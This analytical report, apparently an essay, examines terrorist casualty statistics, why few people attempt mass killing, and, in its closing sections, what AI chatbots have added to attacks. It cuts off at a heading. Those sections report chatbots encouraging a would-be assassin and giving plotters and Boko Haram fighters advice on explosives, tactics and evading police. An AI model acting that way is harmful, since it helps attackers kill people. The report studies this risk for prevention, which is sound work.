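There is one sign that attackers became better at using a weapon. The explosives curve starts at 49 casualties in the decade from 1998, up from between two and 20 in earlier decades. Clauset and colleagues suggest that better explosives technology might explain this rise, but they did not test this. Suicide bombings caused almost three times as many casualties as other bombings, but they did not account for the rise. Many of the later bombings took place in Iraq, where insurgents had experienced bomb-makers and looted military explosives, so supply and organisation could explain the rise equally well.

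Across all weapons, the typical death toll hardly changed in 38 years, while assault rifles, bomb manuals and the internet spread. Clauset and colleagues also conclude that major attacks did not become much more frequent. These attacks came every 6.9 days on average from 1977 to 1997 and every 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006. Those intervals understate the change, because their method's size threshold for a major attack also rose. Attacks of any given large size so became more common in the data, though partly because the data began to include domestic attacks in 1998.

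Attacks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made up 11 percent of the total but were more likely to be very large, with an exponent of 2.0 compared with 2.5 elsewhere. This may be because advanced technology gives attackers more destructive options, or because attackers choose rich countries for their most ambitious attacks. Clauset and colleagues think politics must be part of the explanation, because eight of the 30 member countries suffered 89 percent of the OECD's most severe attacks.

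### How likely was an attack as large as 11 September?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the September 11 attack on New York and used the remaining attacks to estimate how likely an attack of that size was. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500 people.

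They first draw a random sample of attacks from the data, as large as the original dataset, in which some attacks appear several times and others not at all. They then fit a curve to the largest attacks in the sample, usually those with ten or more deaths, and use it to calculate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. They repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. The repetition also shows how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

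The power law gave a chance of 30 to 35 percent over the 40 years, depending on the method used to choose the curve's starting point. Two other curves, which fit the data about equally well but fall off faster at very large sizes, gave 19 and 11 percent. By any of these estimates, the attack was unlikely but not extremely so. The estimate from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which defines terrorism more broadly, was 53 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 12 to 85 percent.

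A simplified version of the calculation needs only three numbers. The data contain 994 attacks with ten or more deaths, and with an exponent of 2.4, the chance that such an attack reaches 2,749 deaths is

(2,749 / 10)^−1.4 ≈ 0.00038, or about 1 in 2,600.

The expected number of attacks that large is 994 × 0.00038, or about 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, which is about 32 percent.

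Suppose a new technology either doubles the number of attacks or leaves that number unchanged but makes large attacks relatively more common, lowering the exponent from 2.4 to 2.2.

| Case | Attacks with 10+ deaths | Exponent | Expected attacks with 100+ deaths | Chance of at least one with 2,749+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical record | 994 | 2.4 | 40 | 32% |
| Twice as many attacks | 1,988 | 2.4 | 79 | 53% |
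| Same number, heavier tail | 994 | 2.2 | 63 | 69% |

Doubling the number of attacks produces more attacks with 100 deaths, but the lower exponent produces more attacks with over about 320 deaths. Attacks would have to triple to raise the risk of another 11 September as much as the lower exponent does. A tool that helps existing attackers kill more people can therefore matter more than one that creates new attackers, even if it has less effect on the number of attacks each year.

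Nobody knows whether any real technology would shift the exponent by 0.2. Such a shift would also be hard to detect, because estimating an exponent to within about 0.2 takes some 200 attacks that each kill ten or more people, and that many attacks with a single new tool would already be a disaster.

### Objections to the estimate

The journal published six replies alongside the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several dispute the shape of the curve for very large attacks. Clauset and Woodard considered bombings the most likely source of an attack as deadly as 11 September, with a 37 percent chance of producing one. Mohler (2013) found that the curve did not fit the 40 or 50 deadliest bombings well. When Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 bombings with more than 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4 percent.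 Mohler also pointed out that the main model gives a one-in-twenty chance that the deadliest attack in such a record would kill 12,000 people or more, and asked whether knives or firearms could ever kill that many.

Reich and Porter (2013) used a more flexible curve and found that the estimated chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September depended on the minimum death toll at which the curve started. The chance was 9 percent with a minimum of ten deaths, 1 percent with 50, and practically zero with 100, though only 33 attacks met that last threshold. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where tropical storms cause most of the extreme cases, so data on ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to them.

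The stated margins of error may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data with known answers. Its 90 percent intervals should contain the right answer 90 percent of the time, but in two of the six tests they did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard warn that a flexible curve fitted to a few dozen attacks can reflect chance rather than a real pattern. They prefer the power law partly because it is simpler and partly because it is the only candidate with a published explanation of why attack sizes would follow it. But they concede that statisticians have no clear way to choose between curves fitted to different numbers of attacks.

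An estimate of practically zero is hard to accept for an attack that happened. Reich and Porter could answer that 11 September had different causes from ordinary attacks, which is plausible because a plot in which 19 men hijacked four airliners has little in common with a typical car bomb. But then we can't use data on car bombs to estimate how likely the next such plot is, so the low estimate isn't reassuring. The range of 11 to 35 percent is good evidence that the attack was not a freak event, but it depends too much on the choice of curve to be treated as a measured risk.

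### The record since 2007

The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 158,987 deaths from terrorism between 2007 and 2025. Yearly deaths peaked at 10,882 in 2015 and fell to 5,582 in 2025, the lowest in the series. Encrypted messaging, cheap drones and AI chatbots all spread during that decade, so any increase they caused was smaller than the decrease from other causes.

The main cause of both the rise and the fall was war. Countries with an armed conflict suffered 98 percent of the deaths. Deaths in Iraq have fallen by 99 percent since 2007, while the share of the world's deaths in the Sahel, the region along the southern edge of the Sahara, rose from under 1 percent to more than half. All twenty of the deadliest attacks in 2025 took place in sub-Saharan Africa. Most were raids by armed groups on villages and army posts. In three of the twenty, all in eastern Congo, attackers beheaded people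 or killed them with machetes and other blades, and each attack killed between 43 and 70 people. These groups could kill so many people without new weapons because they were organised and the state was weak. Armed groups in Colombia have adopted a newer weapon, the drone, and used it in 77 attacks in 2024 and 2025, but the country accounted for only 4 percent of the world's deaths in 2025.

The totals depend heavily on the database. *Last Year Saw the Biggest Jump in People Killed By Terrorism Ever* (OODA Loop, 2015) quotes a count of 32,658 deaths in 2014, three times the peak in the institute's current series. The institute also produced that earlier count, but was then using the GTD (Michigan Public, 2015). Most of the gap therefore comes from the change of database.

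Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance that 2012 to 2021 would see another attack as deadly as 11 September. They put it at 19 to 46 percent if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, 4 to 12 percent at 400 a year, and 64 to 94 percent at 10,000 a year. No attack in those ten years killed as many people as 11 September.

This result fits the middle scenario, in which such an attack was less likely than not. It is harder to reconcile with the highest scenario, and attacks may have been closer to that level in the worst years. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law would produce six or seven a year that kill more than 100 people. Zenko's *Orlando Massacre and Global Terrorism* reports 28 in the GTD for 2014 alone. The institute's newer series has five for 2024 and one for 2025. If the GTD is the better guide to that decade, the power law made another attack on the scale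 of 11 September very likely, and the absence of one supports critics who think the probability of very large attacks falls faster than the power law predicts.

The verdict also depends on what counts as one attack. In June 2014 the Islamic State murdered well over a thousand captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq, and two months later it killed thousands of Yazidis, a religious minority, within days. Databases may treat such killings as terrorism, as war crimes or as many separate incidents. Schoenberg (2013), another of the six replies, warned that the line between terrorism and war depends on one's political perspective. The Hamas attack of October 2023, which killed 1,150 people according to the institute's data, came after the forecast period.

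Smaller groups have also killed hundreds at once. A bomb that destroyed a Russian airliner over Sinai in 2015 killed 224 people, according to Johnston, and a truck bomb in Mogadishu killed nearly 600 in 2017.

Nine of the ten deadliest attacks between 1970 and January 2024 happened in 2001 or later, according to Statista. This could be because attackers became more capable or because there were more attacks. The number of deadly attacks in the RAND-MIPT data rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mainly because of Iraq and Afghanistan. If deaths per attack follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, twenty times as many attacks would make the deadliest attack of a typical year kill about eight times as many people, even if attackers' weapons and skill stayed the same.

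### What can a quiet record rule out?

No terrorist has exploded a nuclear weapon or started a pandemic. The simplest way to draw a conclusion from this record is to ask how high the risk could be without making the absence of such attacks implausible.

If a type of attack happens at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of none in n years is e^−rn, which falls to 5 percent when r × n is about 3. After n years without an attack, we can therefore rule out rates above about 3/n per year with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

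| Years without an attack | Upper limit on the yearly rate | Chance of an attack in the next ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 95% |
| 35 | 0.09 | 58% |
| 80 | 0.04 | 31% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 10% |

The nuclear age is about 80 years old, so the absence of nuclear terrorism does not by itself rule out a risk of 31 percent per decade, slightly above the 29 percent in Bunn's worked example. AI chatbots reached the public only four years ago, so even a record with no attacks would rule out very little.

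These are upper limits, and the real risk may be far lower. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to turn such a record into a single best guess, gives a 1 in 82 chance of an attack in the year after 80 years without one. But both the limits and the best guess assume that the risk is the same every year.

White (2013) shows how badly that assumption can fail. Assassins killed no US president in the 75 years to the end of 1864, then killed three between 1865 and 1901. In 1864, someone using the previous forty years as a guide would have predicted no assassinations in the next forty. The same method in 1902 would have predicted about five in the twentieth century, when there was only one.

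When a technology is spreading quickly, most of its use is recent, so years without an attack are less informative. Suppose the number of users doubles every year for ten years and the risk is proportional to the number of users. Total use over the decade is then only about twice that of the final year. Ten years without an attack therefore provide about as much evidence as two years at the current level of use, and the upper limit is 1.5 attacks a year instead of 0.3.

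Attackers can also take a long time to find the most harmful use of something they already have. Ransomware became a big business 17 years after cryptographers described how it could work. Hijackers had seized hundreds of aircraft since the late 1960s, usually to bargain or escape, but none had flown an airliner into a skyscraper before 2001. Applying the rule of three to those hijackings would have put the chance of the next one ending that way at no more than about 1 percent. That estimate would have been correct for past hijackers, but al-Qaeda had a different aim.

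A record of few attacks can also depend on continued police work. The estimates miss this because, as Gill (2013) objects, the databases mostly leave out foiled plots. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that from 2022 to 2025 the authorities foiled 68 percent of plots by adults and 97 percent of plots involving a minor. If they had foiled 94 percent of the plots involving a minor, twice as many of them would have gone ahead.

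Counting attempts instead of years would help, but there have been too few attempts involving the most dangerous weapons. If six groups have tried to get a nuclear weapon and all failed, the next could still have up to a 39 percent chance of success, at the same 95 percent confidence level.

For a technology that could kill everyone, even a very long record without a disaster may mislead, because only survivors can look back on it. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each have a 50 percent chance of destroying themselves within a century. About 500 survive, and all of them see a century without a disaster, just as the survivors would if the risk had been 1 percent. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. They disagree about how much it matters, because safer civilisations are more likely to survive, so survival could be at least weak evidence of safety. The effect is negligible for attacks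 that kill thousands, because nearly everyone survives to record them.

### The most dangerous technologies did not spread

A more important bias comes from which technologies are in the record at all. Dynamite, rifles and encryption spread widely, but governments kept nuclear weapons and smallpox to themselves, and most never sold military nerve agents to the public. The technologies that many people could get were therefore, on the whole, less deadly than the ones they couldn't.

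Suppose 20 new technologies appear and four of them would let a small group kill thousands of people. Governments restrict those four and let the other 16 spread, and no catastrophic attack follows. A historian could truthfully write that 16 dangerous technologies had spread without a catastrophe. That would be a reason to worry less about a new technology that resembled the 16, but it would not be evidence about what would have happened if the other four had spread.

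The actual selection was less systematic. Governments let dynamite spread because mines and railways needed it, without knowing how attackers would use it. Fissile material is scarce partly because it is hard to make, and it would have spread slowly even with weaker controls. Historians also introduce the opposite bias, because they are more likely to study technologies that became notorious weapons, as Cronin did with dynamite and the AK-47, than ones attackers ignored.

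The best test would be a technology that a government considered too dangerous and tried to restrict, but that spread anyway. Strong encryption is the closest example, and the surge in terrorism that the FBI's director predicted did not follow. But encryption doesn't kill anyone directly, so we can't infer from its history what would happen if a weapon capable of killing thousands became as easy to get.

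## Why do so few people with access to lethal means use them for mass killing?

Surveys suggest that about 80 million American adults own a gun. In 2022 and 2023 the United States had seven or eight public mass shootings a year, or about one for every ten million owners. The main reason must be that most people do not want to murder strangers. But thousands of people have joined violent groups or plotted attacks on their own, and most of them killed few people or none.

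There are at least six possible reasons. Attackers may not want mass death, may care more about belonging or status than about results, may lack skill, or may not have thought of an effective method. The police may catch them during planning, or defenders may block a method soon after someone first uses it. All of these can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when killing gets easier.

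### How many deaths do attackers want?

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, wrote that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". According to *Catastrophe Update*, none of the leading groups of the time, such as the IRA and Italy's Red Brigades, had killed in large numbers. Jenkins later wrote in *The New Age of Terrorism* that terrorists held back because they had moral limits and a self-image to protect, and because they wanted to hold the group together, keep their supporters and avoid a crackdown.

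Jenkins (1976), in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, rated a nuclear explosion among the least likely terrorist threats because mass casualties did not serve terrorists' goals. If he was right, we should expect groups that could kill more people to hold back, as the IRA did when it telephoned warnings. We should also expect death tolls to rise when attackers stop caring what a wider public thinks. No terrorist nuclear explosion has happened, but that is weak evidence for his view because the scarcity of fissile material could explain it just as well.

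Religious terrorism is a better test. In *Holy Terror*, Hoffman (1995) argued that religious militants were much readier than secular ones to kill on a large scale. *Is Religious Terrorism More Dangerous?* (Dawson 2024) reviews later studies, most of which support Hoffman. One found that jihadist groups were 41 to 77 percent more lethal than other groups between 1970 and 2017, after allowing for factors such as state sponsorship and the use of suicide bombing. In Iraq, al-Qaeda's affiliates carried out a third of all Islamist attacks but caused 96 percent of the casualties from such attacks.

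Religion may not be the whole reason. Graig Klein, one of the researchers Dawson covers, finds that groups attacking across borders cause more casualties whatever their beliefs. He suggests that these groups have less reason to worry about alienating the people they recruit from, which is close to Jenkins's original argument. In a dissenting study, Sebastian Jäckle and Marcel Baumann tested nine measures of brutality on data from 1970 to 2011 and found no clear general trend.

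Jenkins himself changed his mind about many of the newer groups, though he notes that even jihadists argue over how many Muslim deaths are acceptable. The change in these groups matters for forecasting because it owed little to new weapons. Attackers who wanted to kill more people did so with the same explosives and rifles.

Some American mass shooters have changed in a similar way. *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?* (Lankford and Silver, 2020) examined the 34 public mass shootings between 1966 and August 2019 that killed eight or more people. It found explicit evidence that the attacker wanted fame or attention in a quarter of the cases before 2010 and 56 percent of those since. At least 13 plotters said they wanted to exceed the death toll of the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado.

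There were only 16 cases in the earlier period and 18 in the later one, so chance could explain some of the difference. It is also easier to find out what recent attackers wanted, because many of them posted online, although Lankford and Silver think investigators were just as thorough in earlier decades. The average number killed rose from 6.2 to 9.1, but the median stayed at five, so the increase came from a small group of very ambitious attackers rather than from mass shooters in general.

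### Belonging and status

*What Terrorists Really Want* (Abrahms 2008) argues that people become terrorists mainly to form close ties with other members. Most research on terrorism instead assumes that groups choose violence because they expect it to bring political results. Abrahms points to habits of terrorist groups that make little political sense, such as rejecting generous compromises, changing their demands, fighting rivals who share their aims and refusing to disband after the original grievance has gone.

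The essayist Gwern Branwen collects more evidence for this view in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*. Of 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4 percent got what they demanded. Former Colombian guerrillas said they had stayed partly for the company and because the group made them feel important.

In a second essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Branwen argues from death tolls that killing cannot be terrorists' main aim. Simple ways of killing many people exist, yet terrorists prefer bombings and hijackings, which are difficult and often fail. The argument has some force, but it unfairly compares ordinary terrorist attacks with a list of the worst mass murderers in history, who are on the list only because they killed so many. Low death tolls could also result from terrorists' lack of skill or from good policing.

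Several researchers think Abrahms overstates his case. Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009), in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, reply that his puzzles have strategic explanations if we consider how leaders deal with their own supporters. For example, a leader may reject a compromise to prevent a split. The economist Claude Berrebi, quoted in *Why Is Terrorism so Hard?*, objects that nobody can call terrorists irrational without knowing which of their many goals they care about most.

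Terrorism also sometimes gets results. *Does Terrorism Work?* (Gould and Klor, 2010) compared areas of Israel that suffered more and fewer attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, but beyond a certain level of violence the effect reversed. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas, 2014) found that rebels in African civil wars were more likely to get a place in negotiations, and won more concessions, when they carried out more terrorist attacks. But a survey of civil wars by Virginia Page Fortna, cited in *Forum 27 (2021) on Max Abrahms. Rules for Rebels* (Wirtz, Crenshaw and Cronin, 2021), found that groups that attacked civilians usually did not win, although they lasted longer.

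We can infer little about motives from a 4 percent success rate, since people often pursue goals they are unlikely to reach. Most new businesses also fail, but that isn't evidence that their founders didn't want to make money. The evidence that friendship draws individuals into violent groups seems stronger than the evidence that the groups have no political aims.

The dispute may matter less for the number of deaths than it appears to, because both kinds of group have a reason to avoid a massacre. A strategic group risks hardening the other side if it uses too much violence, and a group that exists for its members' company risks a response that could destroy it. Neither reason applies to a lone attacker who wants to be famous. He has no organisation to protect, and killing more people brings him more coverage, so his desire for status can increase the number of deaths.

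### Skill, and what capable people have to lose

Many attackers are bad at planning and carrying out attacks. The Times Square bomber's device failed even though he had trained for the attack, and American intelligence came close to uncovering the September 11 plot. Attacks may be hard for nearly everyone, or capable people may rarely attempt them because they have careers and families to lose.

Attackers do not seem to be unusually poor or uneducated. Branwen cites the psychologist Ariel Merari, whose team interviewed the families of 32 Palestinian suicide bombers and found that the bombers resembled the rest of the population in education and social class. RAND researchers who studied the financial records of al-Qaeda in Iraq estimated that its members were giving up at least half of their lifetime income, so some people join despite having a lot to lose.

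Technical education does not reliably prevent extremism either. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied several hundred Islamist extremists from the Muslim world. Of the 207 whose university subject they could establish, 93 (45 percent) had studied engineering, nearly four times the share they expected from the number of male engineering students in the same countries.

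Gambetta and Hertog think extremist groups contain so many engineers because engineering attracts more people with a strong desire for order and certainty, and because many graduates in the Middle East were angry that they could not find work that matched their qualifications. They found little support for the explanation that groups recruit engineers to build bombs. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers were in demand, there was no such excess. This fits the idea that capable people hold back from violence when they have good prospects, and suggests that they are less likely to do so when those prospects disappear.

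Even so, almost no engineers become terrorists. If one graduate in a million became a terrorist, a fourfold excess would mean one engineer in 250,000. An engineering degree also does not give someone the particular skills needed for a biological or nuclear weapon. The finding shows that technically trained people can be more inclined to violence than other graduates, not that they are more dangerous attackers.

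The more that good prospects deter skilled people from mass killing, the more the danger would grow if attackers no longer needed skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 would kill thousands if they could, and that one in 1,000 has the ability. If the two are unrelated, 80 people in a world of eight billion have both. If capable people are a tenth as likely to want to attack, only eight do. A technology that gave everyone the ability would raise the number to 80,000 in either case, which is a thousandfold increase from 80 but a ten-thousandfold increase from eight.

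### Tylenol, lorries and copycats

Sometimes an easy method goes unused for decades and then several people use it in quick succession. In 1982 someone put poisoned capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, on shop shelves around Chicago. Seven people died, and nobody has been convicted of the murders. Shops had sold medicines in unsealed packaging for generations, so the poisoner needed no new technology.

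The American Food and Drug Administration received about 270 reports of suspected tampering in the following month, and judged about 36 genuine. Some of the increase in reports came from people looking more closely at what they bought, but we would expect real cases to increase too if potential poisoners had lacked the idea. Most of the copycats did much less harm than the original poisoner. The best-known later killers, in Washington state in 1986 and 1991, each killed two people with poisoned medicine, trying to disguise a murder for insurance money as a random poisoning.

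Vehicle attacks are harder to interpret. A woman in Prague killed eight people with a lorry in 1973, but no wave of imitators followed. In 2010 al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire* suggested using vehicles, again with little immediate effect. In September 2014 a leader of the Islamic State, Muhammad al-Adnani, told supporters in the West to kill people by any means they had, and a month later a man in Quebec killed a soldier with his car. In July 2016 a vehicle attack in Nice killed 86 people. Over the next 13 months, attackers used vehicles in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona.

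The idea had been in print for almost six years before the Nice attack. Potential attackers seem to have lacked a successful example, or a movement that urged them to follow it. A simpler possibility is that the Islamic State increased the number of people who wanted to attack. Its supporters also carried out more shootings, bombings and stabbings in these years, which we would not expect if only the idea of using a lorry had been missing.

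But attackers kept using the method after the group's peak, including people who had nothing to do with the group. In Toronto in 2018, a man who hated women killed 11 people with a van. In Zhuhai, China, in November 2024, a driver killed 35, and the police said he was angry about his divorce settlement. Nobody knows whether these men would have chosen another weapon if they had never heard of the Nice attack.

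The evidence of copying is more direct for mass shooters. Lankford and Silver found that the attackers in half of the deadliest American shootings since 2010 had cited or studied an earlier one, compared with a quarter before 2010. Shootings by attackers who had done so killed 48 percent more people on average than the others. Part of that gap may arise because determined attackers do more research of every kind. Lankford and Silver recommend that news organisations change how they cover attackers, so that killing many people no longer brings fame.

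### Getting caught while planning

An attack that takes longer to prepare gives other people more chances to notice. Jenkins writes that secrecy and the fear of infiltration shape every terrorist organisation. According to Wirtz and colleagues' summary of work by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, leaders also have to communicate with their followers to control them, and the police can trace those communications. For example, American intelligence found Osama bin Laden by first identifying his courier.

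The risk of discovery can rise quickly with the number of plotters and the time they need. Suppose each plotter independently has a 5 percent chance per month (an invented figure) of giving the plot away. A lone plotter who needs a year has a 54 percent chance of staying hidden, while a group of five has less than 5 percent. If the group could prepare in three months instead, its chance would rise to 46 percent. Saving time can therefore help a group almost as much as improving its members' skills.

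We would then expect simple attacks by one person to succeed more often than complicated ones by groups. Attacks in the United States fit this. Between September 2001 and 2019, none of the dozens of attempted bombings and hijackings there killed eight or more people, while 23 public mass shootings and one vehicle attack did. But bombings are also harder to carry out than shootings, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to the police.

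Long planning is not always a disadvantage to the attacker. At least 44 percent of the deadliest shooters planned for more than a year, compared with 9 percent of active shooters in general. The attacks planned for more than a year killed 85 percent more people than the other attacks in Lankford and Silver's sample. They also prompted more warnings to the police beforehand, so better use of those warnings could prevent some of the worst attacks.

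The number of foiled plots probably overstates how many attacks the police prevent. Some suspects, like the Portland bomber, whose fake bomb came from the FBI, might never have found a real weapon. But the count also misses people deterred by the threat of arrest, who leave no record. People who act alone and tell nobody are the hardest to catch, but Jenkins doubts they can organise a major operation, because that takes trust, which is difficult to build online.

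### Defences that follow the first attack

Within weeks of the Tylenol murders, the American government required tamper-evident packaging for most over-the-counter medicines. Congress made tampering a federal crime the next year, and manufacturers moved away from capsules. Fatal poisonings continued, including those in Washington state, but no later case of medicine tampering in the United States killed as many people as the Tylenol murders.

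Airlines had a similar experience. After several years with dozens of hijackings, the United States began screening all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings became rare almost at once. Cuba, the hijackers' favourite destination, also helped by agreeing a month later to prosecute or return them. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased, as some attackers changed their method instead of giving up.

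Packaging and airport screening worked well partly because they covered every product or passenger. Vehicles are harder to control, since no city can put barriers along every pavement, but better brakes can help. The lorry used in the 2016 Berlin attack killed about a dozen people. It was reportedly stopped within 100 metres by automatic brakes, which the European Union requires in new lorries for road safety. The lorry used in the Nice attack had travelled nearly two kilometres.

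These defences explain why a method fades after a few attacks, but not why so few people used it before the defences existed. Medicines were unprotected for decades before 1982, so the lack of earlier poisonings must have had more to do with motives or with nobody having thought of it.

### What would change if killing became easier?

A new technology could weaken some of these protections and leave others alone.

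| Why attacks are rare or small | What this depends on | Effect of a technology that makes attacks easier |
|---|---|---|
| Few attackers want mass death | Motives | Little direct effect |
| Groups want to survive and keep their members | Motives | Little direct effect, but lone attackers who want fame could kill more |
| Capable people rarely want to attack | Motives and ability | Much weaker protection if novices no longer need skill |
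| Nobody has demonstrated the method | Ability | Weaker protection if the technology suggests methods or spreads examples |
| Planning leads to discovery | Outside controls | Weaker protection if attackers need less time, fewer helpers or fewer purchases |
| Defenders adapt | Outside controls | Depends on whether they can respond before the attack is repeated |

Cars provide a rough test of how much mass killing is limited by people's motives alone. More than a billion people can drive, an attack takes almost no preparation, and most streets have no barriers. Yet even in 2016 and 2017, only a few drivers worldwide killed ten or more people by ramming a crowd. That is fewer than one in 100 million drivers per year. Lack of skill and the risk of discovery can't explain much of this, so the main reason must be that very few people want to do it.

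Drivers rarely ram crowds, which is reassuring about weapons that kill dozens. It is weaker evidence about weapons that could kill thousands, because the people who want them may be different. Someone who hopes to bring about the end of the world, as Aum Shinrikyo's leader did, could not do it with a lorry. Most drivers who would never ram a crowd would presumably not start a pandemic either, but if a billion people had the means and one in 100 million of them tried each year, there would still be ten attackers a year.

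Defences would also help less against such a weapon. Manufacturers began sealing medicine bottles after the first poisoner had killed seven people. If the first use of a new weapon killed thousands, a defence developed in response could at best prevent a second attack.

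## What has AI added to attacks so far?

AI could weaken several of the protections that have kept mass killing rare, especially attackers' lack of skill and the time they need to prepare. By December 2026 many attackers had used it. It is harder to establish whether AI gave them any uplift, meaning a better chance of success than they would have had with a search engine, a manual or an accomplice.

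Attackers adopt popular products like everyone else, so the number of plots involving AI would rise even if AI were useless to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people plan attacks each year and the share who use chatbots rises from 10 to 60 percent. The number of plots involving AI would rise from 10 to 60 a year, while the total stayed at 100. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects many more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI will cause many more attacks, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), an article by the German broadcaster DW.

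### Plots that involved chatbots

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had discussed his plan with a chatbot girlfriend called Sarai, which encouraged him. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, later wrote that he knew of no other case in which someone had apparently discussed planning an attack with a chatbot. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes later ones, including a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on police in Israel.

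The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has found at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (Renard et al., October 2026) analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. It focuses on preparations for violence rather than propaganda, which had been extremist groups' main use of AI. In one recent case, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 whom they suspect of planning a school attack with AI's help.

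A dozen plots on two continents in nearly two years is not many compared with the 16 terrorist bomb cases that US federal prosecutors brought in 2024 alone. But police often do not publish what a suspect asked a chatbot, so the true number of plots involving chatbots is probably higher.

Small Wars Journal (2025) compiled a database of plots and attacks from 2025 and found three main uses of AI. Plotters asked AI how to do things such as avoid detection and make explosives. They also generated images of the planned attack and refined their tactics with a chatbot.

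The table below lists six completed attacks that reports have linked to AI. Information on AI use comes from the Hudson Institute for New Orleans, ASIS International for Las Vegas and Finland, GNET for Palm Springs, McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) for Delhi, and The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) for Tumbler Ridge.

| Attack | Reported link to AI | Killed, excluding the attacker |
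|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, January 2025 | Smart glasses used to scout the area | 14 |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions to ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police | 0 |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Conversations with AI during planning | 0 |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Months of chatbot help with a manifesto and plans | 0 |
| Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT used to research bomb-making | 12 or more |
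| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker over violent activity | 8 |

Several of these attacks could plausibly have happened without AI. The Las Vegas attacker, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel, was a serving special forces soldier. The Finnish attacker was a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates, which takes no technical instruction.

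A chatbot can also affect whether someone attacks at all. In the formula for counting attacks, its encouragement would raise the share of people who try, rather than their chance of success. Emily Klein of Moonshot, which counters online extremism, told DW that chatbots can validate people's grievances and encourage what they already believe, but said there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. Chail's case shows that a chatbot can encourage a would-be killer, but he was also mentally ill, and nobody can say what he would have done without it.

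### Boko Haram's use of AI

The best evidence on organised groups comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, published a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in the country's north-east. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the movement's rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS.

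The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek for much more than propaganda. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* lists bomb-building, weapons repair, planning, security and logistics. In one case, ISWAP fighters asked AI how to jump defensive trenches. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich told AFP that the groups had dedicated AI units and trained members to use chatbots. She had expected adoption to be slower and less systematic.

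One former fighter gave Juelich a plausible reason for this, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). "Trial and error can kill you," he said. "AI gives you accuracy." In the American bombing figures for 2004 to 2006, bombs that went off too early killed more people than explosive bombs that went off as intended, so advice that prevented such accidents would be valuable to a bomb-maker.

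An armed group may also be able to do more with good advice than a lone amateur could. Boko Haram already has explosives, places to test them and experienced members who can spot a wrong answer. If what it lacks is technical advice, a chatbot could help it considerably. A lone plotter would still need materials and somewhere to work.

But the interviews cannot show how much difference the chatbots made. The 27 people interviewed are not a random sample, because they had left the movement and agreed to talk. Some may have exaggerated to impress a foreign researcher or to shift blame for the violence from themselves to the group's technology. Even those who described their chatbot use accurately cannot know how the same operations would have gone without it. Boko Haram was already killing thousands of people a year in the mid-2010s, long before chatbots could have helped it.

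Juelich's methods make it less likely that interviewees invented their accounts outright. According to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and said it took a lot of trust-building to get people to talk. She interviewed each person about twice on average, and members of two groups that fight each other gave broadly similar accounts. The interviews are good evidence that the factions used AI widely, but much weaker evidence that AI made them deadlier.

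Groups can also learn from each other without AI. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). The paper concludes that groups have so far passed human skill to each other rather than knowledge from AI.

### What chatbots tell a would-be attacker

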